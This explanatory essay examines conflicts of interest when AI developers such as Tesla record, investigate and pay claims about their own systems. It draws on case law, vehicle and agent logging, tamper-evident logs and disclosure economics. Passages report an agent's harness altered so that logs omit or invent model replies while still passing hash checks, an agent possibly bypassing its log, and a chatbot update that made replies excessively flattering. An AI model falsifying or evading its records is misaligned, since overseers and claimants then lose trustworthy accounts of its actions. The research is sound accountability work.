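# Conflicts of interest when AI developers adjudicate claims about their own systems

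## When one company records, investigates, decides and pays

When an AI system causes a loss, the person or business that suffered it can ask the system's developer for payment or repair. The developer often has the only detailed record of what the system did, and it usually investigates the failure too, since few outsiders have the means. Some developers also adjudicate the claim, deciding whether the claimant is right and how much to pay. They then pay out of their own funds, so they stand to lose money by agreeing with the claimant.

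Most of the experience so far comes from cars, because crashes regularly produce claims and many new cars have driver assistance, software that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. Tesla, the American carmaker, writes its own driving software and owns insurance companies that cover its customers. BYD, a Chinese carmaker, guarantees to pay for certain losses itself. Claims about chatbots, and about AI agents that carry out tasks for users, are newer, and the procedures for handling them are less settled.

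### The path of a claim

Suppose an ordinary car runs into the back of another at a traffic light, and its driver blames the brakes. The police may come and write a report. The owner has the wreck, including its event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The driver's insurer sends an adjuster to examine the damage, decides what the policy covers and pays. If the adjuster suspects the brakes, the insurer has a financial reason to prove they were at fault, because after paying for its customer's car it can recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The manufacturer becomes involved only then, as the accused, and it faces a company with its own engineers and lawyers. Anyone still dissatisfied can sue, and then appeal.

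Now suppose that one company built the car, wrote the software that was steering it and sold the driver the policy.

| Stage | Ordinary car | Car, software and insurance from one company |
|---|---|---|
| Making the record | Police, witnesses, event data recorder | The same, plus detailed data that the car sends to its maker |
| Keeping the record | Police and owner | Police and owner; the maker keeps the detailed data |
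| Investigating | Independent insurer, sometimes police or a regulator | The maker and its insurer, sometimes police or a regulator |
| Deciding | Independent insurer | The maker's insurer |
| Paying | Independent insurer, which can pursue the manufacturer | The maker's insurer, which could pursue only its own corporate family |
| Hearing an objection | Insurance regulator or court | Insurance regulator or court |

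In the second case, the police still come and the courts are still available, but there is no independent insurer with both a motive to blame the car and the money to try. The customer handles everything through one channel. Tesla tells policyholders that the quickest way to file a claim is its app, where they can also review repair estimates and book a service appointment. Tesla also says its insurance arm collects information from the vehicle to help settle claims.

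In many claims, none of this matters much. A customer whose policy covers damage to the car gets a scraped bumper repaired whether the driver or the software misjudged the gap. But the cause also affects whether the customer's premium rises, whether other owners learn of a defect, and whether the maker owes an injured person more than the driver's policy would pay. That extra amount can be large, because insurance policies have a limit and a manufacturer's liability for a defective product often does not.

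### A conflict of interest is not yet bias

A decision-maker has a structural conflict of interest when it stands to gain from one answer, even if all its decisions are unbiased and correct. An outsider can establish the conflict from an organisation chart and a set of accounts. Bias is harder to show because the evidence of how someone reached a decision is usually in the decision-maker's own files.

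Lawyers have long preferred to disqualify decision-makers who have a conflict of interest without waiting for proof of bias. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces the maxim that nobody may judge their own case to Justinian's Roman law code. Its leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, in which the court held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed practice could not be judge, minister and party at once. In Dimes v Grand Junction Canal (1852), the House of Lords went further and held that the Lord Chancellor should not have heard a canal company's case while he owned shares in it, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

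Vermeule himself calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". American legislators set their own salaries, federal judges rule on motions that accuse them of bias, and many agencies investigate and prosecute cases that they then decide. He defends some of these arrangements because an impartial decider may be unavailable, too expensive or too ignorant, since the people with a stake in a question have the most reason to learn about it. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, largely for the sake of expertise. For Vermeule, then, a conflict of interest is never enough to show that an arrangement is wrong. One also has to ask whether anybody could avoid the conflict, and whether avoiding it would be worth the drawbacks.

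His examples come from public law and fit a company only in part. A medical board, for example, does not pay damages when it rules on a doctor. He also uses the analogy of early rounds in local tennis tournaments, which have no referees, so each player calls the balls that land on their own side. The system is shaky, but it works because a player who cheats can expect the same in return. A claimant has no such check on a developer, because the claimant has no decisions to make in return.

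### Metropolitan Life v. Glenn

In Metropolitan Life v. Glenn (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which MetLife both judged claims under Sears's employee disability plan and paid the valid ones itself. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, received benefits for 24 months after showing that she could not do her own job. MetLife also sent her to a law firm that helped her apply for federal Social Security benefits. An administrative law judge found that her illness kept her from doing any job that existed in significant numbers, and three-quarters of her backdated award went to MetLife to offset what it had paid her. To keep her plan benefits past 24 months, she had to meet much the same standard again, but MetLife decided that she could do sedentary work and refused to extend them.

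Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, held that a company that both evaluates and pays claims has a conflict of interest. MetLife reasonably replied that an insurer sets its fees to cover the claims it expects, so a single payment hurts it less than it would hurt an employer paying directly, and that an insurer that handles claims badly will lose customers. Breyer answered that the customer here was the employer, who buys insurance for other people and may care more about a low rate than about accurate decisions. He added that Congress had set a higher standard for benefit plans than the market does.

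The majority then held that judges should weigh the conflict as one factor among several. Where a plan gives its administrator discretion, judges still defer to the administrator and apply no special burden of proof, but the conflict can decide the case when the other factors are closely balanced. It counts for more when the insurer has a history of biased claims handling, and for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", when the company has separated its claims staff from the people who watch its finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. In Glenn's case, MetLife had stressed one medical report that favoured denial, played down others and withheld some of the evidence from its own experts. Those failings, its reversal on whether she could work, and the conflict together justified the lower court in setting the denial aside.

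All nine justices accepted that MetLife had a conflict. Chief Justice Roberts would have counted it only where evidence showed that it had motivated or affected the denial. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, argued that who makes a decision doesn't change whether it is reasonable, and that a conflict bears only on whether the decider acted from an improper motive. He also complained that a test with unspecified weights makes every outcome unpredictable. That complaint is fair, but under the alternative a sick employee would have to prove what went on inside an insurance company. Justice Kennedy accepted the majority's framework but would have sent the case back so that MetLife could show what safeguards it had.

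The ruling concerns employee benefit plans under the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act and does not bind AI developers. The Act requires plan administrators to decide claims solely in the interests of the plan's members, a duty that a developer does not ordinarily owe to people its product injures. For disability benefits, federal regulations published online in the eCFR also require plans to ensure that the people who decide claims are independent and impartial, including in how those people are hired, paid and promoted.

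MetLife's claimants also have better access to independent evidence. Glenn's own doctors had written the medical reports, and a federal agency had made its own finding about her, so the judges could check MetLife's decision against evidence that the company had not produced. Someone who blames a car's software for a crash may have nothing comparable, because the detailed record comes from the company that wrote the software.

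### The case for developers handling claims themselves

A developer knows its system better than any adjuster does. It can read the data without hiring an expert to decode it, and if its software was plainly at fault, it can pay the same week. It can also fix the braking software after a run of similar crashes, whereas an independent insurer can raise its premiums but can't change the software.

Insurance Journal's *Tesla Insurance Turning ‘Nightmare’ Claims Experience Into ‘Dream’* (2022) reported that Tesla's executives made the case for this arrangement on an earnings call that year. Zachary Kirkhorn, then the chief financial officer, said that Tesla receives notice of the accident, prepares the estimate, can do the repair in its own collision centres, and tells its engineers what it learns about costs. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that Tesla sees exactly what each crash cost and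 considers how to change the car or its software to make the next one less likely. He hoped to offer same-day repairs, while customers of other insurers might wait a month. A company that pays for crashes does save money by preventing them, but it also saves money by paying less for each one, which the executives said little about.

Having one company handle every step does not guarantee that claims are handled quickly. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the Ohio Department of Insurance found at least twice in 2023 that Tesla had broken the state's rules on handling claims, including by failing to communicate with a policyholder promptly. Two findings in one state do not show how Tesla performs on average, but they are evidence against the promise that a customer who has an accident will face "no argument".

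The better argument for letting companies decide claims is that most people have few alternatives. *Corporation as Courthouse*, a law review article, points out that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, let alone a judge, while departments such as Apple's customer service handle hundreds of millions of disputes a year. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars often has no realistic way to get a decision except from the company. The article also notes that companies guard these processes as trade secrets, and that some consider factors such as a customer's social network when deciding how to treat a complaint.

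Company-run schemes can also handle large losses quickly. Remus and Zimmerman (2015), in *The Corporate Settlement Mill*, describe how the oil company BP opened claims offices within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon spill, as federal law required. In eight weeks it paid over $144 million to nearly 30,000 claimants, or roughly $4,800 each, which was faster than any court could have managed. But few rules specified who qualified or what documents they needed. After the cruise ship Costa Concordia capsized in 2012, the cruise company offered each passenger a little over $14,000, with no legal expenses, while a planned class action sought at least ten times as much. Passengers who accepted the offer had little way of knowing what they were giving up. Remus and Zimmerman would allow such schemes only with outside checks, including a say for claimants in the design and closer review by judges of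 the waivers that claimants sign.

Hospitals offer the most encouraging precedent. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began looking for its own medical errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007. New claims, lawsuits, the time to resolve a claim and liability costs all fell after the change, as Harvard Gazette's *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (2010) reported. A before-and-after comparison at one institution cannot rule out other causes, and one of the researchers, Allen Kachalia, said that several factors might explain the drop. Lower costs also don't show that patients were treated fairly, because they could mean either that candour left fewer people angry enough to sue or that people settled for less.

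Later programmes elsewhere support the modest version of the claim. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that liability costs did not worsen dramatically at hospitals that adopted this approach, and improved significantly at some, but that few hospitals have made the process reliable. A developer relying on this precedent would have to copy its hardest part, which is to look for its own failures and disclose them to people who may not have known they had a claim.

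### Customers and strangers

Nearly every argument in the developer's favour concerns its customers. A customer chose the product, agreed to its terms and can buy from someone else next time, so a company that treats customers' claims unfairly risks losing sales. The contract may also limit what the customer can claim and where. A pedestrian or another motorist has not agreed to that contract, so they can ordinarily sue in court under the general law of civil wrongs, and may have claims against both the driver and the manufacturer. But they have no account with the company and no future purchase to withhold, so MetLife's argument about market discipline hardly applies to them.

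In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, and federal officials opened an investigation (Claims Journal, *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency*, 2026). *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla Model Y that was turning left when it killed a teacher and mother of five. Tesla holds the video of that crash, and according to its data, driver assistance was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another fatal crash, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a school board member. According to Tesla's data, which contained redactions, driver assistance was on in that crash too.

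Strangers' families can sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but it can also end before a court rules on the cause. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla quietly settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance system. The crash had also prompted a defect investigation into the software.

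## What AI systems record and who can read it

A car with driver assistance can hold several records of the same crash. They differ in how much they contain, how long they last and who can read them. The most detailed records are usually the hardest for a claimant to obtain.

### Records of a car crash

The event data recorder is the easiest to read, because US regulators set a common format for it in 2006. That format covers speed, braking and accelerator position for only the five seconds before a crash, sampled twice a second. Later research found that five seconds was often too short to show what happened at an intersection or as a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, phases in recordings of 20 seconds at ten readings a second between 2028 and 2031. Police and other investigators can read the recorder with special equipment,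 and Tesla's *Event Data Recorder Retrieval* lists the cables and adapter that Tesla cars need. But the readings mostly describe how the car moved and what the driver did. When Tesla released public tools for its recorders in 2018, Electrek noted that the tools did not provide the logs of Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system.

The driving computer has its own storage. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard, with data that can go back to the day of purchase. The card uses a proprietary format, and he calls extracting the data "super painful". The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, decrypted Tesla's stored data in 2021. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that the laboratory found data on speed, steering angle, pedal use and how Autopilot was operating,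 and that cars could store the data for more than a year.

After a collision, a Tesla also sends the company a package of video, recorder data and messages between the car's internal components. In a fatal Florida crash in 2019, the upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that court testimony described this as standard practice. The best record of a crash could therefore pass from the customer to Tesla within minutes, although in this case a specialist later recovered the package from the car.

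The manufacturer's servers also hold telemetry from ordinary driving. Tesla's *Disclaimers*, a section of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists "to defend Tesla" among the company's permitted uses of this data. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives no fixed retention periods and warns that the data may not capture an entire event, for example if the car loses power or its connection.

Owners can get some of this data by requesting a Vehicle Data Report from Tesla, which contains graphs of speed, steering and pedal use, a spreadsheet of the underlying figures, and any video the company has. Singh writes in *Tesla Vehicle Data Report* that no other carmaker provides this information so readily. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Vehicle Data Report (VDR) is now available to Company Car Drivers*, private owners wait up to 30 days, while company-car drivers now get the report directly.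 Dashcam recordings stay in the car, according to WhichCar's summary of Tesla's privacy policy, so an owner may also have independent video. An injured pedestrian has neither the dashcam video nor a way to request the report, since the request form only offers vehicles attached to the requester's own Tesla account.

### The ethical black box

The proposal to record a machine's decisions as well as its movements came from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the internal state matters because an investigator who could follow a robot's reasoning just before an accident could work out why it made the wrong decision.

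*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest, as is normal for such devices. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives capacities of 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder.

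Records made under the draft have two weaknesses as evidence for claims. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, although recording these was the most distinctive part of the proposal. Each record also ends with a simple checksum, a number calculated from its contents. It reveals accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits the record can calculate a new one.

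The designers also did not expect the box to settle a case alone. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a wearable robotic frame. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the box's data.

### Chatbots and agents

Most popular chatbots run on the developer's servers, so a claimant cannot inspect the system after an incident. The user can save the conversation, but the developer may also hold the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see), the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, and the results of any safety filters. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators may need all of these. They give the example of xAI's chatbot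 Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, but a user with only the transcript could not have told whether the cause was the prompt or the model.

Developers keep some of this material only briefly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they ordinarily stored nothing. These limits protect privacy, but a person who discovers after three months that a chatbot gave them bad financial advice may have the only remaining copy of the conversation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that harms that emerge slowly may require longer retention. Ezell and colleagues propose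 keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period after an incident or when an agent does riskier work, such as spending a user's money.

An agent's log also has to cover its tool calls, which are requests to other programs to take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design for a log that stores, for each action, what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what command ran and what changed as a result. The log also identifies the documents the agent had read, the software versions in use and any other agent that had delegated the task.

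They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues would keep it because it can reveal a misread instruction or even a plan to cheat, though they accept that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The case for keeping it is stronger for claims, because even a misleading explanation can be checked against the agent's actions if it has not been deleted.

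Small gaps in a log format can also decide a case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum fields for an agent's audit record include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent emailed a confidential file but not who received it.

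### Knowing, obtaining, interpreting and comparing

A claimant may not know that a record exists, may be unable to obtain or interpret it, and can rarely compare it with records of similar failures. The developer can have an advantage at each of these points, and removing one advantage leaves the others in place.

According to InsideEVs' *Dutch Company Claims It Has Decoded Tesla's Driving Data*, the Dutch laboratory said that Tesla gave investigators the data they asked for, but not necessarily more. Companies ordinarily answer legal requests this way, but it means investigators could miss useful data because they didn't know to ask for it. A private claimant is likely to know less than the investigators did.

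A record can be hard to obtain even when it is known to exist. Tesla may require a confidentiality agreement for data that involves trade secrets, and it forbids recipients to use the data to reverse-engineer its features. Physical evidence can also disappear. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, said that insurers had sold wrecked cars whose parts ended up "strewn all over North America". The specialist who recovered the Florida data told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access and that he could not recover such data after a crash today.

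A party that has a record may not understand it. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in Colorado, the claimants' lawyers and expert had received the car's event data recorder in 2022. Tesla inspected it in September 2025 and argued that it proved Autopilot was off, according to a court filing quoted by MotorBiscuit. Tesla suggested that the other side had ignored or concealed the evidence. The filing gives only Tesla's side, but if Tesla read the data correctly, the claimants had spent three years holding data that undermined their case.

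What a record shows can also depend on which moments it covers. According to Singh, Tesla's report to owners gives the state of driver assistance five seconds before an incident, one second before, and at the incident itself. A report that gave only the state at the incident would show driver assistance as off even if it had steered the car towards an obstacle before switching off.

The developer's hardest advantage to remove is its ability to compare one incident with others across its systems. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road and the driver behind runs into it. The car's log shows one odd event, which the developer can reasonably call a fluke. If 300 other cars did the same after the same software update, a defect becomes much more likely, but only the developer can check. Public databases of AI incidents offer little help because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports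 and, as Ezell and colleagues point out, do not contain activity logs. Comparison can also clear a developer by showing that the software handled thousands of similar situations correctly. However, claimants can't simply be given other users' data, because it would reveal where those people drove or what they told a chatbot.

### What the developer may also lack

Even a developer with complete logs may be unable to explain a failure. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part", in a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues.

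An investigator can run the same input again, but it is difficult to replay exactly what an AI system did. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To reproduce one, an investigator needs the full input, the model version, the random settings and the surrounding software as they were at the time. The developer may have updated or retired the model since. If an agent was using a website, the page may have changed too, and the log may not contain everything the agent saw. Replaying a car crash also requires the old driving software and the sensor data, and the car may have recorded only part of that data.

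A developer that has kept the old version of a system can run the same input a thousand times and count the failures. This would show whether the system tended to fail in that way, which may be enough to establish a defect, but it would not show what caused the claimant's loss. A claimant would find it very hard to run this test without the developer's cooperation.

### How a tamper-evident log works

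A claimant who obtains a log still has to trust that nobody changed it. Tamper-evident logs make changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. Changing the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

In a toy version, an agent pays three refunds and the log records each one. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the refund in dollars. The chain starts from 00.

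| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Own hash | Refund after tampering | Rebuilt previous hash | Rebuilt own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 00 | 25 | $25 | 00 | 25 |
| 2 | $310 | 25 | 85 | $130 | 25 | 05 |
| 3 | $48 | 85 | 43 | $48 | 05 | 83 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from $310 to $130. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 now gets 05, but entry 3 still contains 85, so the change is visible.

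A developer that holds the whole chain can repair the mismatch. It writes 05 into entry 3, recalculates that entry's hash as 83, and does the same for any later entries. The rebuilt chain passes every internal check. Someone outside the company can detect the change only if they already have the original final hash, 43, to compare with the new one.

Two digits would be far too few in practice, because changing the $310 refund to $410 would leave the hash at 85. Real systems commonly use the SHA-256 function, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. Its designers intended it to be practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same hash.

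Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses on a simulated log of 10,000 actions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. When they created a second, internally consistent version of the log, the chain alone never detected it, while comparison with externally stored hashes always did.

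### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside deposit

A developer can also sign a hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. This prevents outsiders from forging entries and makes it hard for the developer to disown a hash it has given to a customer. But the developer has the secret key, so it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

Checking an early entry in a long, plain hash chain against the latest hash means recalculating every link in between, which may involve other customers' records. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, a claimant who wants to check C needs only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The claimant can calculate the root from these and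 compare it with the deposited one.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give just over a million entries, so about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, can prove that one entry belongs to a log of that size. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. A customer could therefore check their own entry without seeing anyone else's.

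The root or latest hash then has to go somewhere the developer doesn't control. This could be a timestamping service, a public log that only accepts additions, or a public blockchain. An insurer or regulator could also keep a daily copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires people to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral third party. They estimated that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost network, with a deposit after every 100 actions. That expense is hardly an obstacle, but the developer could alter an entry before the next deposit. If an agent took one action a second, the developer would have up to 100 seconds to do so, and longer if it delayed the deposit and nobody was checking for delays.

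If the developer loses a log's contents, a deposited hash can show that the log existed but cannot restore it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that deliberately erases the contents of old entries while keeping the chain checkable. This is good for privacy, but a claimant who requests the log after the erasure could find that the contents they need are gone, even though the log passes the check.

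### What an intact log cannot prove

These methods protect an entry after someone has written it, but they cannot show that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI coding agent by altering its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

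Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In one set of tests, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs because it didn't log the model replies it rejected. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The remedy is a second record from a different source. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' logs with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Zhao and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that if every record comes from the party under examination, no reliable test can confirm that all its actions followed the rules. The records would be exactly the same if the party had committed a violation and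 left it out.

In a claim, the second record might come from a bank, an email provider or another motorist's dashcam. A developer that supplies both the agent and the log of its traffic is still only one source. Even an independent record may reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, while the company's mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the fourth email.

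A complete record would still need interpretation. Zhao and colleagues note that a logged approval shows that someone using a particular account confirmed an action, but not what that person understood or who is legally responsible. Readers also find it hard to judge how far to trust a log. Dai and colleagues gave agents' records to three AI models, which identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. All three overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own account, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged only 37% of the carefully altered records, along with 10% of the genuine ones.

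## How unequal access to evidence changes what claims are worth

A developer that holds the only detailed log of an incident can often choose whether to show it to the claimant. That choice affects who would win at trial, whether the claimant can afford to sue, and how much the developer must offer to settle. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, and their first result favoured the side without the evidence.

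### Why a company might reveal bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who cannot lie but may stay silent. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. This result holds even though Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with these buyers again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead them.

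Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. The buyer responds to any omission with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman gains nothing by withholding anything. Milgrom suggested that similar models could describe courtroom battles.

In theory, a developer whose log shows that the software worked properly will produce it and defeat the claim. A developer with a mixed log will also produce it, to avoid being mistaken for one with a terrible log. Only developers with the worst logs have no reason to disclose them, and everyone can infer why they don't. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, claimants would hardly need a right to obtain logs.

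It depends on demanding conditions, though. The claimant has to know that the developer has the log, and the developer has to be unable to fake it. Disclosure must also be cheap, because even a blameless developer may not bother if finding and checking a log costs more than a small claim is worth.

The claimant also has to understand what the developer provides. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A claimant without an expert is in much the same position when a developer supplies three graphs from a log with thousands of entries. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) examines a sender who can leave out data without the receiver knowing how much there was. The sender does best, roughly, by choosing records that look like the complete data from a somewhat better product.

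### When the data might really be missing

Milgrom acknowledged that his model let the buyer detect any withholding, and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that a manager may have no information and no way to prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common theme of later models, in which unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its absence is impossible to prove.

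A developer that says it has no log of an AI system's activity may well be telling the truth, because crashes can interrupt recording and chatbot developers routinely delete old conversations.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 people make claims against a developer, and that a defect caused 300 of their losses. Each log survives with probability *q*, whatever it contains. The developer produces a log only when it shows that there was no defect, and otherwise says that it has no usable data. Among claimants who receive that answer, the chance that a defect caused the loss is:

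0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *q*))

At *q* = 0.8, the developer can defeat 560 of the 700 claims that involve no defect. It has lost the logs for the other 140, so it answers "no data". It gives the same answer to all 300 claimants with a genuine defect, although it has the logs for 240 of them. The chance that a claim answered with "no data" involves a defect is therefore 300 out of 440, or 68%.

| Logs that survive | "No data" answers where there was a defect | "No data" answers where there was none | Chance of a defect | Value of suing |
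|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 100% | $35,000 |
| 80% | 300 | 140 | 68% | $15,900 |
| 50% | 300 | 350 | 46% | $2,700 |
| 40% | 300 | 420 | 42% | $0 |
| 0% | 300 | 700 | 30% | −$7,000 |

A claimant in a civil case ordinarily has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. The developer's silence would be enough by itself to meet that standard if 80% of the logs survived, but not if 50% did, even though the developer would still be hiding 150 logs that show a defect. Silence stops being enough once the developer has lost about 43% of its logs.

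A developer therefore benefits when data loss is plausible. It doesn't have to destroy anything, as long as courts and claimants believe that logs often go missing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the general result that, for a given disclosure policy, a sender's silence suggests concealment more strongly when the sender is more likely to have information. In the example everyone knows *q*, but a real claimant would have to guess it, and the best evidence of how often logs survive is in the developer's own files.

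The result also depends on how common defects are. If a defect had caused only 100 of the 1,000 losses, silence would no longer meet the standard once about 11% of the logs were missing. Even modest data loss can therefore hide the failures of a system that rarely fails.

One possible remedy is to make a developer show that it looked for evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models investors who can see how much a company spent trying to verify its information. They believe that a silent company has nothing to disclose only if it spent enough, and this can eliminate strategic withholding. A developer might similarly pay an outside specialist to search its servers and the damaged car. In the model, however, a company with nothing to disclose spends as much on this proof as it gains from being believed, so honest companies pay for the dishonest ones' bad reputation.

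### From evidence to money

The last column of the table shows how much suing is worth to a claimant. Each claimant has lost $60,000 and would have to spend $25,000 on lawyers and experts, which they could not recover even if they won. A claimant who knows only that 30% of claims involve a defect can expect an award of $18,000 on average, so suing is worth −$7,000. If the chance of a defect is 68%, the expected award is about $40,900 and suing is worth about $15,900. Suing is not worthwhile if the chance is below about 42%, which happens once the developer has lost more than 60% of its logs.

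The $25,000 also depends partly on who holds the evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a claimant may need technical expertise, computing power and specialised tools, all of which a developer already has. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times reported spending more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided, before search results on one of them were deleted. The two sides dispute who was to blame. Few people with a $60,000 loss could pay for such a search, let alone pay to repeat it after a deletion.

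A claimant who expects to lose $7,000 by suing has little bargaining power. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) explains that a threat to go to trial isn't credible when the defendant knows the trial would lose the claimant money. The claimant may still get an offer if the defendant is unsure of this. A developer might not know, for example, how serious an injury is or whether a relative will handle the case for free. But the possibility of bluffing also hurts people with good claims, because defendants make lower offers to everyone and more of the good claims end up in court.

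These figures are based on the assumption that a trial would reveal the truth. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) note in *Settlement and Trial* that economists commonly assume this about courts. The assumption is least realistic when the log is gone, because the judge may then know no more than the claimant did.

### What happens in settlement talks

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models settlement when, as Daughety and Reinganum explain, the defendant knows how likely it is to lose at trial and the claimant does not. The claimant demands a fixed sum. Defendants with weak cases accept because a trial would cost them more, and those with strong cases refuse. Defendants that accept pay less than they would if the claimant knew how weak their cases were, so they have a financial reason to hide that weakness. Only the defendants with the strongest cases go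 to trial, so verdicts alone would make a developer's systems look safer than they are.

A developer that runs its own claims department is more likely to make the offer itself. In the invented example, it only has to match what suing is worth to the claimant. If every log survived, it could settle the 300 claims that involve a defect for $35,000 each, or $10.5 million in total. With 20% of logs lost, it would pay 440 people about $15,900 each, or $7 million, and nearly a third of those settlements would go to people whose claims involved no defect. With half lost, it would pay about $1.75 million, and with more than 60% lost, nothing. The defect has caused $18 million in losses in every case.

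These totals depend on the developer making the same offer whether it has a damaging log or no log, because a higher offer would reveal the log. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Schrag in which negligent defendants similarly copy the offers of careful ones, because admitting negligence would prompt the claimant to search harder for evidence.

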